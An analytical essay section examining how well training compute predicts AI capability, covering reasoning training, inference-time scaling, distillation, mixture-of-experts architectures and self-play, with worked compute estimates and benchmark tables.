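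R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Its answers grew steadily longer, reaching thousands of tokens, as it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often.

Estimates of the compute this took differ widely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. Epoch AI, in an article with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, puts it at one-fifth. The lower figure has better support. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1, the version DeepSeek built for general use, cost $294,000 to train on top of about $6 million for the base model, which is about 5%. Reinforcement learning also tends to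 use chips less efficiently than pre-training, so its share of the operations was probably smaller than its share of the chip-hours.

The gains were uneven. R1-Zero mixed languages and wrote poorly, so DeepSeek built R1 with further rounds of training on a wider range of tasks. R1 scored much higher than R1-Zero on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses (87.6% versus 24.7%), but lower on GPQA Diamond (71.5% versus 75.8%).

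### Large gains from little extra compute

OpenAI's o1 shows the same effect in a commercial model. Epoch AI compared o1 at its "high" thinking setting (o1-high) with GPT-4o, the general-purpose model that OpenAI probably built it from. Epoch AI's best guess is that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o.

The same compute would have raised scores very little as extra pre-training. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, a tenfold increase in compute is associated with about 12 more points on GPQA Diamond and 17 more on MATH Level 5. A 10% increase is about 0.04 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the last column below multiplies those gains by 0.04.

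| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-high | Gain | Expected from 10% more pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 48% | 77% | 29 points | 0.5 points |
| MATH Level 5 | 50% | 95% | 45 points | 0.7 points |

The comparison overstates the effect of reasoning training, because o1-high also thinks for much longer before it answers. But even if reasoning training accounted for only a quarter of the gain on GPQA Diamond (about 7 points), it would still have added more than ten times as much as extra pre-training. The compute figures are guesses, because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o or said how much compute either model took.

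An operation used for reasoning training can improve results much more than one used for pre-training, because pre-training has already done the compute-intensive part. Before any reasoning training, R1-Zero solved about one AIME problem in six, so it had most of the necessary knowledge but seldom applied it well. Reasoning training made the successful approaches more common. It also focused on problems with checkable answers, the kind most benchmarks contain, whereas pre-training spreads its compute over all kinds of writing.

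Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) expresses the gain as an equivalent increase in pre-training compute. The researchers used an S-curve fitted to OpenAI's GPT models to estimate the compute needed to match o1-high's score, then divided it by GPT-4o's compute. The ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Across the models and tests they tried, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

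The result depends heavily on which curve is used. Under the 12-point trend across many models, the same 29-point gain would correspond to a factor of about 260. A curve through successive GPT models is steeper because OpenAI's methods improved as its training runs grew, so some of the gains from better methods are attributed to compute. The researchers acknowledge that this could make their estimate too low.

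They also tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without "extended thinking", and they assumed that it was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, training and extended thinking contributed about equally. Because the two gains multiply, each would be roughly threefold if the total gain is tenfold. This comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because even without extended thinking Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor.

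Reasoning models did better than their counterparts without reasoning training on most benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, but on about 10% they did no better on average. The weak results included a test of creative writing and one of guessing where a photograph was taken. Part of the difference is probably that answers in mathematics are easier to check than fiction, but reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, another open-ended test, where o1 beat the much larger GPT-4.5. Someone who knows how much compute a developer used for reasoning training therefore still needs to know which tasks that training covered.

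### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

Until 2025, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered GPT model with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was an unusually large model without reasoning training, and many people found it disappointing. GPT-5, released that August, did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, and very likely took less compute to train. OpenAI did not publish the training compute for either model, so the compute comparison relies on outside estimates.

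Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the reversal with an illustrative budget. Most developers had been spending about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training. The new reasoning techniques let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
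| With reasoning techniques | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies by benchmark, and the dollar amounts do not come from OpenAI's accounts. But the amounts illustrate why a company would spend additional money on post-training. Doubling post-training adds $2 million to either budget, while doubling pre-training adds $20 million to one and $200 million to the other.

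OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the practice problems for training and the compute for the necessary experiments, since every experiment takes more compute on a larger model. Chips were also scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI would have needed about half of them for three months to continue the old pattern with a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

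Training compute failed to rank these two models correctly. The same company released them within six months of each other, and the one trained with more compute was worse at many things people wanted. This was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the same period.

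More pre-training may still have improved models. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4.5 in both size and post-training, and nobody has published results for a model of GPT-4.5's size with GPT-5's reasoning training. Development compute may also have risen. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, although those totals cover all of its models.

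Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would reverse the pattern and probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that reasoning training could not remain a small share of training compute. Developers were increasing the compute they used for it about tenfold every four months, while pre-training compute was growing about fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would catch up with pre-training in about five months if it started at 10% of pre-training compute, and in about ten months if it started at 1%. After that, further increases in reasoning training would make total training compute much larger.

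The prediction appears to have come true. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it was the company's largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. OpenAI gave no figure in FLOP.

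Running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips as fast as the older H100 would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If Blackwell chips were four times as fast, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁷. The outside estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which Mertens and colleagues used in their regression, is more than three times that. Either Astra's run lasted most of a year, or the estimate for GPT-4.5 was much too high.

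Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives Astra 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best. GPT-5 scores 150, so OpenAI's models gained 16 points in 13 months. OpenAI's largest training run thus kept the company close to the existing trend of 14 points a year.

This time compute and ability increased together, as they should if compute is a good proxy, but how much the compute contributed is unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, all of which changed along with the size of the run. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, scored Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 equally at 53 on its Intelligence Index, six points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing Astra with Fable 5.1 doesn't show how much compute contributed either, because Anthropic has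 not published Fable 5.1's training compute.

The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. OpenAI's announcement uses version 4.1.1 of the same index, in which Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only 0.3 points and trails Fable 5.1 by 4.5. Fable 5.1 also leads Astra on Epoch AI's software engineering index, 167 to 164.

### Thinking time, repeated attempts and tools

A trained model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so an answer with 30 times as many tokens takes at least 30 times as much inference compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord roughly estimates that reasoning training added about 1% to the total training compute of an early reasoning model, while answering at the advertised level of performance took 30 times as much inference compute. Ord attributes most of that model's gain to longer thinking, whereas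 Epoch AI's comparison of the Claude models suggested that longer thinking accounted for about half of the gain.

Scores usually rise with the logarithm of thinking time. On OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, or about 30 points for every tenfold increase and 9 for every doubling. Ord found similar slopes for other models and tests, but some scores levelled off below 80%.

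A user can also run the model several times and take the most common answer. This works if the wrong answers vary enough that none is as common as the right one. For example, if a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and each of six wrong answers in 10%, the most common answer will usually be right. This method raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

Another way is to count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This suits problems where success can be recognised, such as whether a program runs. OpenAI reports such figures for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its failures had been unrelated, four attempts would have solved 96% (1 − 0.441⁴). The actual gain was much smaller because a model that fails a task once usually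 fails it again.

Tools can also improve a model's results without any change in training compute. Epoch AI found that o3 did significantly better with tools than without. The harness, the software that connects a model to a test or a set of tools, can matter just as much. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar environments function, Astra scored 63% with one harness and 99% with another, according to the test's organisers, quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. In its announcement, OpenAI gives only the higher result, as 99.9%, and says that its harness changed two settings without targeting this test.

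| Model | Test | Score | Score with more attempts or another harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 86.7% (most common answer) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 68.7% (any of four attempts) |
| GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 99.2% (any of four attempts) |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 63% | 99% (different harness) |

A model's training compute is the same at every effort setting, but its score can vary, so a chart that plots one score per model shows only one point from a range. OpenAI reports the best result at any effort setting. Artificial Analysis tested Astra at several settings, and the cost per task ranged from $0.82 at the lowest to $3.26 at the highest. If developers let newer models think for longer, a researcher who fits a line through the models' best scores will attribute to training some of the improvement that came from the extra thinking.

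A model may need training before it can benefit from a tool, though, and its score then depends on both. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that R1 could not use search engines or calculators, and expected to fix this with further reinforcement learning.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

Training compute and inference compute both raise scores, so a developer can partly substitute one for the other. Ord cites estimates by Jones in 2021 and by Epoch AI that increasing inference compute 1,000-fold has about the same effect as increasing training compute 100-fold. This ratio is constant on logarithmic scales, so a tenfold increase in training compute matches about a 32-fold increase in inference compute.

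A hypothetical developer has used 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model with 50 billion active parameters. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 1,000 = 10¹⁴ FLOP. The developer wants the ability that 100 times the training compute would give. If the increase is split evenly between model size and training text, the new model is ten times as large and trained on ten times as much text, and an answer of the same length takes ten times as much compute.

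| | Training | Each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Train a larger model | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| Keep the model, think 1,000 times as long | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP |

Training the larger model takes an extra 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it uses 9.9 × 10¹⁶ fewer FLOP per answer, so the two options use the same total compute after ten billion answers. A company with a popular chatbot would do better to train the larger model. A laboratory that wants answers to a few thousand difficult research questions would do better to have the smaller model think for longer, which would use about a hundredth of the total compute. The smaller model's training compute would then be a poor guide to what the laboratory could do with it.

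The exchange rate is approximate, and it holds only where the smaller model can make productive use of a thousand times as much thinking. For some combinations of model and test, performance levels off well before that. Longer thinking helps little, for example, when a question depends on a fact the model hasn't learned and can't look up.

### A one-time gain or a new scaling law

Reasoning training used almost no compute at first, so scaling it up initially took little more. The gains of 2024 and 2025 could be a single jump that future models won't repeat, or the start of a trend like the one in pre-training, depending on whether reasoning training keeps improving models at larger scales.

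Ord argues for the first view. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included one chart for inference compute and another for reinforcement-learning compute, both covering about a hundredfold range. The line for reinforcement learning was half as steep, rising from about 33% to 66%. At these slopes, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. A later chart covering both o1 and o3 fits this estimate fairly well, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

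Combining that ratio with the exchange rate between inference and training, Ord estimates that a gain the size of an older GPT generation takes one of the following:

- 100 times as much pre-training
- 1,000 times as much inference compute
- 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning

A possible reason is that reinforcement learning gives the model very little information. Pre-training corrects the model at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may generate 10,000 tokens and learn only whether its answer was right or wrong. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

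Even with such poor returns, reasoning training improved capability for little extra compute while it was a small part of the total. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute if pre-training stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning before, relative to pre-training | After | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09-fold |
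| 10% | 100% | 1.8-fold |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5-fold |

A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025, Grok 4 used as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training. Ord expected that the other leading companies could perhaps make one more cheap tenfold increase in reasoning training, after which further gains would no longer be cheap.

Ord had to read the slopes from charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and the charts cover only one company's models on one mathematics competition. Epoch AI was more optimistic in 2025. It estimated that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it expected high returns for at least another year. But it agreed with Ord that the rapid growth could not last much longer than that, so the two differ mainly over how much each further increase in compute helps.

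Khatri and colleagues tested the returns directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to the reinforcement-learning compute, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, M the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness of the rise. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run closely predicted the score on unseen problems up to 100,000 hours. Reinforcement learning can thus be predictable within one recipe, as pre-training is.

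The same experiments weaken the case for using compute as a proxy for capability. Training recipes had different performance ceilings, and some that led at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, but an outsider who knew only the total compute could not have known about that choice. The ceiling also rose with model size, so further pre-training can raise the limit on what reasoning training achieves.

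The S-curve is predictable, but it flattens, so it does not guarantee continued gains. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares it with a line that is straight on a logarithmic compute axis and has no ceiling. Both fitted the observed runs almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. Predictions were reliable only up to about twice that compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. An invented example shows why such data cannot settle whether gains have a ceiling. The S-curve starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and a steepness of 1, and the straight line matches its slope at the halfway point.

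| Compute, relative to the halfway point | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| 100 | 59.6% | 86.1% |

The two predictions differ by only 0.2 points at twice the compute, which is less than the noise in most tests, but by 26 points at 100 times the compute. There may also not be a scaling law for every kind of task, and *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues against universal ones. The text stays the same throughout pre-training, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data, which changes as the model improves.

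The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. In the paper *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord predicted that most further gains from reinforcement learning would require ever longer thinking. Astra's results point the other way, since at maximum effort on Artificial Analysis's coding tests it scored seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with a third of the tokens. But Astra came from a larger training run, so its gains may not have come from reinforcement learning.

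OpenAI's figures suggest that the source of progress had shifted away from pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) notes that reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering pretraining loss. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, this loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply during 2026. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute.

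This supports Ord's view that the first gains took little compute, but it doesn't settle how valuable further reinforcement learning is. It also suggests that training compute was most misleading during the changeover, when only some models had reasoning training. Now that the leading developers all use it, and use enough compute on it to noticeably raise the total, differences in training compute between their models should be a better guide to differences in capability than they were in 2025.

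## Distilled models, specialised models and other architectures

Distillation is a harder test than reasoning training for premise 4, the assumption that the final run contains most of the compute that shapes ability. Reasoning training is part of the final run, so a careful count includes it. A distilled model gets some of its ability from another model's training, which the usual count leaves out.

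### How distillation works

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from the token that came next in the text. Suppose a text reads "She poured the tea into a", and the next word is "cup". Training raises the probability of "cup" and lowers that of every other word, so "mug" and "Tuesday" both count as wrong.

In distillation, a larger model that has already finished training, the teacher, first reads the same text and gives its own probabilities. It might give "cup" 60%, "mug" 25%, "glass" 10% and "Tuesday" almost nothing. The software then adjusts a smaller model, the student, to match all of these numbers. If tᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and sᵢ the student's, the error to reduce is

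error = −Σ tᵢ × log(sᵢ)

The student learns from a single sentence that "mug" was nearly right, which it could otherwise learn only from many sentences about tea.

In a looser form of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. This needs no access to the teacher's probabilities, so it also works with a competitor's closed model. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek used this method to make small versions of R1 by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's written reasoning.

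### A student's compute with and without its teacher

Take a hypothetical company with a teacher of 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The company trains a 20-billion-parameter student on the same text to match the teacher's probabilities. Three amounts of compute are involved:

- Training the student: 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Running the teacher over the text: 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
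- Training the teacher: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| What the count includes | Total, in FLOP | Relative to the student alone |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Also the teacher's probabilities | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| Also the teacher's training | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 28 |

Whether this student exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP depends on the counting rule. Erben and colleagues would use the middle row, because they count the work a teacher does for a particular student but not the teacher's own training. If the student had learned from text the teacher wrote, they would use the top row, because other developers could reuse the text. Epoch AI's estimates also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data.

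None of the three totals measures the student's ability well. The top row leaves out the teacher's help. The bottom row includes all of the teacher's training, as if the student had absorbed everything the teacher learned, and if the company made ten students, that training would count ten times. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to convert help from another model into a number of operations.

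Distilling through text can take very little compute. DeepSeek distilled R1 using about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Training a 7-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, on top of its earlier pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, more than 20,000 times as much.

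### DistilBERT and phi-4

An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with half of BERT's layers and 66 million parameters instead of 110 million. DistilBERT averaged 77.0 on GLUE, a collection of nine language tests, which is 97% of BERT's 79.5. The loss was uneven across the tests. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives about 50%, DistilBERT scored 59.9% and BERT 69.3%.

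Training DistilBERT took eight chips about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. Epoch AI puts this at 3% of BERT's compute, but that figure appears to come from Sanh and colleagues' comparison of DistilBERT with RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. RoBERTa took 24,576 chip-hours, and 720 is 3% of that. BERT took less compute than RoBERTa, so DistilBERT used more than 3% of its teacher's compute.

The student benefited from both the probabilities and the parameters of BERT, the teacher. Its average score fell by about 3 points when Sanh and colleagues trained it without matching BERT's probabilities, and by 3.7 points when they started from random parameters instead of copying every second layer from BERT.

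*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent case, Microsoft's phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its training compute was 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a 45th of that used for Llama 3.1 405B, yet phi-4 equals or beats the larger model on many reasoning benchmarks. Much of its training text was synthetic, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher.

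| Benchmark | What it tests | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 80.4% | 74.6% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 84.8% | 88.1% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 63.0% | 84.8% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 3.0% | 39.4% |

A student model can outperform its teacher if the developer selects the student's training data. For Phi-4, Microsoft generated several answers to each question and kept the most common one. It dropped questions whose answers all agreed, because they were too easy, and questions whose answers were entirely inconsistent. It also tested synthetic code by running it. Phi-4 did well on mathematics competitions held after Microsoft had collected the training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

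The SimpleQA result shows that the gains were narrow. A small model can store fewer facts, but size cannot be the only reason for phi-4's low score, because its predecessor of the same size scored 7.6%.

Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, or 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and considers this an extreme case. That is enough compute for a model with about 260 billion active parameters to write each of the roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens once. Microsoft's process also involved drafts, criticism and rewriting, so the true figure could be higher. Adding a quarter to phi-4's total hardly changes its position on a logarithmic chart, but including GPT-4o's own training would change it a great deal, since Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1, which it assumes was built on GPT-4o, is about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

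Other models also help by judging answers. For Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a group of models wrote answers and a model such as GPT-4o graded them. Erben and colleagues calculate that training on the graded pairs took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training. This figure excludes the compute used to train or run the other models. Training on the pairs raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2.

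### Teachers of the same size

By 2026, many developers were distilling from teachers no larger than the student. Reinforcement learning in one domain tends to weaken a model's skills in another. To avoid this, DeepSeek trained a separate version of V4 for each domain and used these specialists as teachers for a single final model. The final model writes its own answers and learns from the teachers' probabilities at every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer. Hugging Face reports that Nvidia used more than ten such teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

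Distillation can also replace reinforcement learning in small models. In Alibaba's Qwen3 report, it gave better results with about a tenth of the chip-hours.

A compute total for the final run could leave out all the specialists' training. If training each of ten specialists took 2% of the compute used for pre-training, the total would omit an amount equal to 20% of pre-training compute. That is a modest error on a logarithmic scale, but reasoning training has a large effect on ability relative to the compute it uses. Unlike Microsoft with GPT-4o, these developers trained the teachers themselves and could report the compute.

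### Hooker's case against scaling

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that small models now routinely beat much larger ones, and that the gains from adding compute are becoming less reliable. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outscores Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from the United Arab Emirates, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters.

An earlier essay, Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), gives broader evidence from two years of results on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Over that period, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Hooker attributes this to better data and techniques that add little training compute, including distillation. According to Dubach's summary of the newer essay in *The Most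 Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), Hooker also holds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss.

These comparisons use parameter counts, which exaggerate the difference in compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developers used about 3.5 trillion.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6ND, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
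| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |

Falcon 180B has 22 times as many parameters but took only about five times as much compute to train. It also came out seven months earlier. Scher's median estimate of catch-up progress, 16-fold a year, implies about a fivefold saving over seven months. That roughly matches the difference in compute between the two models, though a single pair is weak evidence for the rate.

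The leaderboard trend also has a weakness because it compares the best small model with every large one. As developers submit more models, the best small score can only rise, while old and badly trained large models stay on the list.

A common reply to Hooker is that small models benefit from the compute used to train large ones. This is true of phi-4 and the models distilled from R1. Distillation is therefore weaker evidence that compute matters less, because someone first had to train the teacher model. The reply explains much less about Llama 3 8B, whose performance comes more from the amount and quality of its training text.

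The largest model in a family is usually the best, as with Meta's three sizes of Llama 3, and Mertens and colleagues found that more compute was the main source of progress at the frontier up to March 2025. But the largest training run does not always produce the best model. GPT-4.5 is one example, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably also inefficient for their size.

Hooker is therefore right that a large model soon loses its advantage, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses a fixed compute figure for several years. The examples are much weaker evidence that additional compute has stopped improving the leading models.

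### Whether followers can keep up

MIT IDE (2026), a research group on the digital economy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects cheaply trained models to approach the best ones as returns to compute diminish. In the corrected loss formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, loss above its floor falls as compute to the power −0.18 when model size and the amount of training text are well balanced. If a leader always has 100 times a follower's compute, the formula therefore implies that the gap between their losses shrinks as both use more compute.

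| Follower's compute, in FLOP | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.157 | 0.069 | 0.088 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.026 |

The gap in loss shrinks by more than two-thirds even though the ratio of compute stays the same. But a small gap can still matter on hard tasks, so models whose losses converge may still differ in ability.

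The evidence so far is mixed on whether open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. The best open-weight models, many of them from developers with less compute, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports that open models take half as long with each generation to match the first closed model of its kind. These findings can both be true, since followers may copy each breakthrough faster while the leaders also produce new ones faster.

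In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considered whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could close the gap by being more efficient. These companies could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Inventing methods takes many experiments, which favours companies with more compute, and leaders can also copy followers' methods. Training on a stronger model's outputs is the only one of the three that clearly helps followers more than leaders.

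How much it helps depends on the test. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek's students kept very different shares of its ability:

| Model | MATH | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 94.3% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 92.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 83.9% | 33.8% | 28.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scores almost as high as R1 on MATH but only 70% as high on AIME. R1 is close to the maximum score on MATH, which hides some of its advantage.

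There is little evidence from wider sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, although the mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI guesses from such cases that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

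Followers may also have more training data than DeepSeek's distilled models did. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and the alleged ten million exchanges could amount to 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used. But leaders can keep their best models private, and a follower probably still needs its own reinforcement learning. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that the focus on distillation overlooks the practice problems used in reinforcement learning, which followers can buy at a steep discount some time after the leaders do.

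If Epoch AI's guess is right, a follower's model performs on average like one trained with several times as much compute, and on a narrow test such as MATH, like one trained with far more than that.

### Equal compute in different architectures

Even without a teacher, two models trained with the same number of operations can differ because of their architecture, the way their parameters are arranged and connected. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests a design in which the model grows during training, from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters in the largest run. At equal compute, this design reached a lower loss than a standard Transformer, and its advantage widened with scale, as it did in the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. A test run eight times larger than any used to fit the trend did slightly better than predicted. Better training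 text, in contrast, improved both designs by a constant factor.

Mixture-of-experts models raise a different difficulty. Unlike a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, they keep many of their parameters in separate blocks, called experts, and use only a few of these at a time. They can therefore store a lot of information at little cost in compute. DeepSeek-V3 compares as follows with two hypothetical dense models trained on the same 14.8 trillion tokens:

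| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | 6ND, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, small | 37 billion | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Dense, large | 671 billion | 671 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |

DeepSeek-V3 should do better than the small dense model, because it has 18 times as many parameters to store what it learns. It should do worse than the large dense model, which applies all its parameters to every token. Its position between the two is disputed. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at a constant factor of two, which is smaller than in the studies Forethought cites.

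With a twofold compute advantage, DeepSeek-V3 would match a dense model trained with 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ordinary count, based on active parameters, would be half that figure, and a count based on all parameters would be about nine times that figure. Active parameters are therefore the better basis unless the advantage is more than about fourfold. Neither count reflects the extra memory that the unused experts take up.

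### Go, arithmetic and proteins

Outside language models, most of the compute can go into producing the training data. AlphaGo Zero, built by Google DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself. Before each move, its network picked out promising options and a search program explored how the game might continue from each. The network then trained on the improved choices the search produced. According to Erben and colleagues, generating one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took about 10¹¹. Counting only the training steps would therefore miss about 99.8% of the compute.

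The newsletter AI Snake Oil describes self-play as a kind of distillation, in which a slow process generates data to train a fast one. In self-play, the slow process depends on the network's current skill, so other developers could not easily reuse the data. Erben and colleagues would therefore count all the compute used to generate it, unlike the compute used to generate GPT-4o's text for phi-4.

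DeepMind's longest AlphaGo Zero run produced about 29 million games of self-play. At roughly 200 moves a game, that comes to 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the compute used to train GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human but can do nothing else, while GPT-3 can write passable prose on most subjects but plays Go badly. Their nearly equal compute doesn't show which is more capable, because there is no common test for comparing them. Self-play is also hard to extend to other subjects. It works in Go because the rules fully define the game and determine who has won, and according to AI Snake Oil, few other domains are likely to benefit as much.

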